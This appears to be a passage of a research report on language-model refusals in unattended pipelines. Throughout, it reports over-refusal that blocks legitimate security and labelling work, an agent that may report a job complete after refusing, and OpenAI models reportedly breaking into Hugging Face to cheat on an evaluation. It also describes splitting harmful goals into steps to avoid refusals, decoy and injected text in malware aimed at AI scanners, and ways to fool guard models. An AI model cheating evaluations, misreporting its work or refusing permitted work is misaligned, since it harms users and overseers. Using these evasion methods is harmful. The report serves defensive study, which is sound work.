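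OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 21 of its 90 runs. It never refused four of the nine tasks, including the retrieval of a public protein structure, but refused 70% of runs on two tasks central to the design work. If refusals were independent, a program that tried each of the eight practical tasks once would face no refusals only about 4% of the time. That estimate is based on ten runs per task, and a program that retried refused tasks would get through all eight more often.

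Grok 4, a closed model, is the clearest example of a model treating a whole project differently from its parts. It refused all ten requests to plan the project but refused in only one of the 80 runs on the practical tasks that carry it out. The published example of a practical task still describes the overall aim, so Grok may have reacted to the kind of output requested, a complete plan or a small piece of work, rather than to whether the goal was hidden.

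Models that accepted a task did not always complete the project. None of the open-weight models achieved a perfect score on every practical task, even once in ten runs. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 stopped before finishing in 10% to 80% of runs, depending on the task. A program would get nothing usable from such a run, much as if the model had refused, but better training or software could remove this obstacle without changing the model's refusals.

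### A ransomware prototype

The closest direct test of malware is *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), from New York University. The researchers built a prototype that relied on a language model and ran without human direction, and they tested it only in a controlled environment. The model received one task at a time, never the whole plan, and the researchers used no jailbreak. They ran gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on their own server, so the refusals they observed came from the models, not from a provider's filter.

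Refusals mattered most on the step that read private files. The table shows how often that step succeeded in ten runs of each model on each of three kinds of simulated target.

| Target | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 20% | 90% |
| Company server | 10% | 100% |
| Industrial controller | 40% | 90% |

These are success rates, and the paper gives no separate count of refusals. Raz and colleagues attribute the larger model's low rates to frequent refusals, but some of its failures may have had other causes. Across all targets, the step succeeded in 7 of 30 runs with gpt-oss-120b and 28 of 30 with gpt-oss-20b. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 10% to 42% and 78% to 99%, so the difference between the models is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the differences between targets could easily be.

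The larger model's refusals fit the idea that a model can refuse a step only when the step itself shows signs of harm. This request made clear that the files might hold private information, and in one refusal that the paper reproduces, the model's reasoning cites this as the problem. At least one other step also led to some refusals, but otherwise both models completed most steps in most runs.

A refusal did not end the run. In the example that the paper follows in detail, the program repeated its request several times, gpt-oss-120b refused each time, and the program went on to the remaining steps. The refusal cost it only some detail in its final output. For a harmful program, then, it matters less how often a model refuses than whether it refuses a step that the program can't do without. (A legitimate pipeline that skips a refused step may end up with a gap in its results that nobody notices.)

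Two models from one family can't establish that bigger models refuse more reliably, and the same two models gave similar results in the long-text study. A high refusal rate in chat also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse when a harmful goal is divided into steps. The smaller model refused 99.8% of AgentHarm's requests in chat, yet it carried out the file-reading step almost every time.

The experiment also has no comparison condition in which the models received the complete goal in one request, so the results don't show how many refusals the division into steps prevented. A better test would send the same steps to several families of open-weight models, once alone, once with the overall goal stated, and once as part of a legitimate program. Comparing the first two conditions would show the effect of hiding the goal, and the third would show how many useful programs a stricter model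 would obstruct.

### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from the University of Toronto, reaches a much more sweeping conclusion. Its prototype worm, malware that copies itself between machines, uses no commercial AI service, so the paper calls centralised safety controls "structurally irrelevant". The worm relied on an open-weight model from 2025 that the researchers did not fine-tune and do not name. In 15 seven-day trials on an isolated virtual network, it spread to an average of about 20 of the 33 machines.

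That description is correct for controls that a provider operates. In their FAQ, Guan and colleagues list service refusals, content filtering and rate limits, none of which applies to a local copy of the weights.

Trained refusals don't depend on a provider's controls. The NYU prototype ran without any such controls, and gpt-oss-120b still refused. Guan and colleagues discuss these refusals separately and argue that an attacker who fully controls the machine can get around them. This is plausible given the evidence on edited weights, system prompts and fixed reply openings, but the worm paper doesn't test it.

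The paper by Guan and colleagues contains no measurements of refusals. They had a language model classify why attempts failed, using a fixed list of reasons. The list covers mistakes such as misidentifying a weakness or writing faulty code, but it has no category for refusals, so the classifier would have had to assign another reason to any failure caused by one. Each target also required hundreds of model calls, so occasional refusals could have had little effect on the outcome and gone unnoticed.

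The worm's spread shows that any refusals were too infrequent to stop it. Because the researchers withheld the prompts and the model's name, readers can't tell whether the model seldom refused, refused often but gave way on later attempts, or received prompts written to avoid refusals. The researchers are setting up a process to give vetted researchers access to the worm. Someone with that access could count the refusals, which would probably be the most useful new evidence on this question.

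### Malware found in use

No refusal rates appear to have been published for malware that investigators have found in use, such as CLOSEDQUORUM. Investigators who recover a program may find its stored prompts, but the model's replies usually exist only on the machines where it ran. If the malware uses a known open-weight model, a laboratory could send the recovered prompts to the same weights many times and count the refusals.

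Even then, a low refusal rate in recovered malware could be misleading. Malware developers presumably test their prompts and discard the ones that a model refuses, so the programs that investigators find are more likely to contain prompts that work. The model may have refused many earlier versions, and those refusals may have led some developers to give up.

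## What happens after a refusal when no person reads it

When a model refuses in a chat, the user can see this and decide what to do next. A program receives the refusal as a string, just as it would receive an answer. If its code identifies the string as a refusal, it can stop the job, retry the step or send the request to another model. Otherwise, it stores the refusal as if it were the result.

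### Recognising a refusal

Besides the phrase lists and judge models described earlier, *Measuring What Matters* (2025) says software can detect refusals using small classifiers trained on them. Phrase lists take the least compute, but they work badly on ordinary text.

Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, tested methods for detecting refusals on OpenOrca, a public training set of 4.2 million answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. An open-weight judge model labelled the whole set five times and, in all five passes, found that 54,004 answers (1.28%) withheld what the prompt asked for. Many of these are honest reports that a text doesn't contain the answer, not safety refusals. A widely used phrase list caught only 6.3% of the 54,004, and most of the answers it flagged were normal ones that contained words such as "I cannot". WildGuard, an open classifier, found 94.1% of the non-answers in a hand-labelled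 sample, but it flagged seven times as many answers in the full set as the judge did.

A filter can miss refusals because of punctuation. In one dataset from *Refusal Is Not Scored*, 20 of Llama 3.1's refusals had a curly apostrophe in "can't", but the filter matched only a straight one, so those refusals passed as data. As a result, Llama seemed to refuse prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans. With the apostrophe corrected, the ratio was 1.76.

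### Refusals stored as data

The same study shows how stored refusals can distort a result. The researchers passed all the refusals to seven tools that score text for bias. One word list flagged only 1.6% of refusals in the first dataset and 3.3% in the second, so it counted nearly all of them as unbiased. In the first dataset, including the refusals lowered the average bias score for North Koreans from 2.16 to 1.95 times the score for Americans. Their inclusion therefore made the group that Llama refused more often seem to receive fairer treatment. Another word list flagged every refusal because the list included the word "can".

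A better scoring tool would not solve this problem, because each tool scores one reply at a time and the unfairness is a difference between two groups' refusal rates. The study recommends reporting each group's refusal rate separately.

The right way to handle a refusal also depends on the task. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that a phrase search found 708 refusals, about 5%, in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's replies to a set of 14,000 medical questions. The researchers dropped those replies, but in a disinformation task they counted refusals as correct answers. Both choices are reasonable, but a program can't make them unless its developer has written a rule for each task.

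A 5% refusal rate can go unnoticed for a long time, but a very high rate is hard to overlook because the job produces almost nothing. In *PersonaHate* (2026), which generates examples for training hate-speech detectors, three hosted models refused 96% to 100% of direct requests.

### Ten steps with a 5% refusal rate

The earlier calculation for a harmful goal split into ten steps also applies to legitimate work. If a model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing each step, and any refusal stops the run, about 60% of runs finish ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The table shows what 1,000 such runs would produce under different ways of handling refusals.

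| What the program does | Runs that finish | Finished runs with a refusal in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any refusal | 599 | 0 |
| Retries once, with an independent outcome | 975 | 0 |
| Retries once, but the same prompt always gets refused | 599 | 0 |
| Stores the refusal and continues | 1,000 | 401 |

The last row is probably the worst for the operator, even though every run appears to succeed. Real retries fall between the two middle rows because repeated attempts at one prompt tend to have the same outcome.

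The 60% figure is also correct only if refusals at different steps are independent. If all the refusals fell in the same 5% of runs, 95% of runs would finish. If no run had more than one refusal, only 50% would.

Measured refusal rates for harmless work vary widely around 5%. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open-weight models labelling tasks, using prompts that also assigned a persona. On average, the models refused 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, 5.6% to rate politeness and 1.4% to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the time and Qwen2.5 32B never did. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than older ones, but Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2%, compared with 0.2% for the earlier Gemma 7B. The personas raised refusals in most of the models, so labelling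 prompts without one would usually get fewer refusals.

Pipelines are less likely to finish security work. At the 6.6% refusal rate that Campbell and colleagues measured for Llama 3.3 70B on legitimate defence requests, a ten-step pipeline would finish about 51% of the time. Some kinds of task drew far more refusals. At the combined rates of the three models they tested, an agent given one task each in incident response, malware analysis and system hardening would complete all three about 30% of the time. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might report the job as complete even after a refusal.

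Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, had models examine a set of logs in panels of four reviewers and counted a panel only if all four delivered a valid report within a limited number of retries. In early tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable, safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts, 10 of the 20 planned reviews never arrived, and no panel was complete. If half of all reviews fail at random, a panel of four has only a 6% chance of being complete. These tests used a hosted service and an account that already had relaxed safeguards for security professionals. Formatting errors can have the same effect. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned an invalid format in 15 of 29 attempts and also completed no panels.

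Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* suggests a gateway that sends refused prompts to a second model that the operator controls. This lets legitimate work continue, but a harmful request is then stopped only if both models refuse it. If one model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the other 20%, and the refusals are independent, both refuse only 18% of them. Such a gateway makes most sense for tasks that someone has already approved.

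### Malware that tries to provoke a refusal

Some attackers now try to make the AI in security software refuse. *GuardBreaker* (2026), by the Slovak security company ESET, describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads further malware and contains a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET believes the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

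ESET does not report that the comment defeated any scanner, and BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reporting names no model or product that the technique got past. The case is therefore evidence only of what the attackers intended.

A similar trick did work on some models. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) gave several models a malicious software package that opened with text meant to trigger safety filters. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every setup. Gemini's filter blocked it through the API, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and pointed out both the decoy and the hidden code. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun a correct analysis before the filter removed it.

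Results from one file and one local model can't show that open-weight models generally resist this trick, since a decoy might also trigger their trained refusals. But downloaded weights don't include the filters that stopped the analysis in Cohen's test.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, studied 84 malware samples that contain text aimed at AI analysis. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The text has to be readable to influence a model, so defenders can also search for it.

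Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on the scanner's code. If the code counts a missing verdict as "nothing found", the malware passes. Cohen recommends treating a refusal as no result and sending the file to a conventional scanner, an isolated test machine or a person.

### Attack logs that hosted models blocked

Refusals can also obstruct defenders when nobody has planted a decoy. In July 2026, an autonomous agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI later said its models had done this while looking for information to help them cheat on an evaluation.

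According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack logs with hosted models. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. The work took hours instead of days, and the credentials in the logs never left the company's systems.

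In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng presents the case as clear evidence that open models increase safety. Hugging Face concluded more narrowly that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The blocks came from guardrails around the hosted models, so they are weak evidence of how trained refusals differ between open and closed models. Hugging Face doesn't name the hosted models, although *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face also doesn't say whether GLM-5.2 refused anything. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most single requests that stated a malicious purpose, but a request to reconstruct an attack from logs doesn't state one. The analysis succeeded partly because people noticed the blocks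 and chose another model. An unattended pipeline with no fallback would have stopped, or perhaps produced an empty report.

### Safety classifiers

An operator who wants protection beyond a model's own refusals can add a separate safety classifier, often called a guard model, to check prompts, replies or both. Several have open weights, including Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Researchers usually summarise their accuracy with the F1 score:

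$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which introduces a competing guard, gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 80.9 out of 100 on six tests of harmful replies, and Nemotron-3.5-Safety averaged 80.2. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 80 would mean that the guard misses a fifth of harmful replies and a fifth of the replies it flags are harmless.

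A guard model's false alarm rate varies with the material it checks. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama-Guard-3-1B and ShieldGemma-2B each blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions, but also 6.4% and 1.3% of harmless ones, respectively. At those rates, if a guard checked each of ten harmless steps, about 52% of runs would get through with Llama-Guard and 88% with ShieldGemma, even if the model never refused. In *Exstill* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged 17.8% to 29.2% of a set of apparently harmless prompts. ShieldGemma's low rate on medical questions didn't hold in *TRACE* (2026), where the ShieldGemma models had far more false alarms than misses. An operator therefore needs to test a guard on the program's own requests.

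For agents, it also matters when the guard checks the work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents that act in a physical setting. Without a guard, the agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks. When Llama Guard checked what the agent perceived, it raised false alarms on 2.7% of safe tasks, and completion fell only to 59.2%. When another guard, EMBGuard, checked the agent's plans, false alarms rose to 26.8% and completion fell to 45.2%.

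Guard models can also mistake harmful replies for refusals. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added refusal phrases to 282 harmful replies without changing the harmful content. WildGuard had flagged 67.4% of the original replies. Adding a refusal phrase at the start changed its verdict to harmless for 37.7% of all the replies, leaving about 30% detected. Adding neutral sentences changed the verdict for 0.7%.

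The cause is probably WildGuard's training data, in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "harmless". Two guards trained on a wider range of safe replies changed their classification of only about 5% of replies, hardly more than with neutral sentences. The weakness matters because models sometimes write a refusal and then produce the harmful output anyway, as earlier sections showed. Suppressing a few internal components reduced the average error across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%.

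Some guard models can also signal to a program whether a reply is a refusal. *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 90 to 91 for Qwen3Guard on this task, much higher than those of phrase lists. Llama Guard can't do this because it has no refusal label.

### Statuses, logs, people and tool limits

A program can keep refusals out of its results by recording each response's status separately from the answer. Useful values include "answered", "declined by the model", "blocked by a filter" and "invalid format". The output format must also allow the model to decline. Partial answers need their own value, because even people find them hard to classify. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97.2% of refusals but only 48.6% of partial refusals.

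A guard's fixed message is easy for a program to recognise, but it gives less information than a model's own refusal can. When Llama Guard blocked questions before they reached Llama 3.1 8B in the medical study, a score for the quality of the system's refusals fell from 96.2% to 1.3%. The model had been explaining the danger, and the guard replaced those explanations with a standard sentence. Losing them would matter to a patient, though perhaps not much to someone running a labelling script.

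Logs should record whether the model or a guard refused. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that a guard's own share of the refusals credited to it can be as low as 0% or as high as 99%. Logs should also identify the model file, chat template and generation settings, because each can change the refusal rate. A sudden rise in refusals could then point to a faulty update or to decoy text in the incoming files.

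Some refusals need a person's attention, but Cisco Talos points out that waiting for human review during an attack may give the intruder time to finish. In the ten-step example, sending every first refusal to a person would interrupt 401 of 1,000 runs. If the program first retried each refused step once, and the retries were independent, only about 25 runs would need a person.

The operator's software can restrict which files an agent opens and which addresses it contacts, and can require approval for some actions. Unlike a refusal, these limits don't depend on what the model writes, so they still apply when the model refuses in words while calling a forbidden tool, or when a summary of the conversation omits an instruction.

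### What a malicious operator can leave out

The operator chooses whether to install the classifier, the refusal status, the logs, the human review and the tool limits, so a malicious operator can omit them all. Such an operator might keep the refusal status so that the program can tell when to try another model. The ransomware prototype from New York University continued after a refusal without such a mechanism.

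If the operator leaves the weights unmodified, the model keeps its trained refusals and any knowledge gaps the developer created by filtering the training data. The other obstacles are on machines the operator doesn't control. The systems under attack have their own permissions and defences, and a program that borrows somebody else's model server has to get past any safeguards the server's owner installed.
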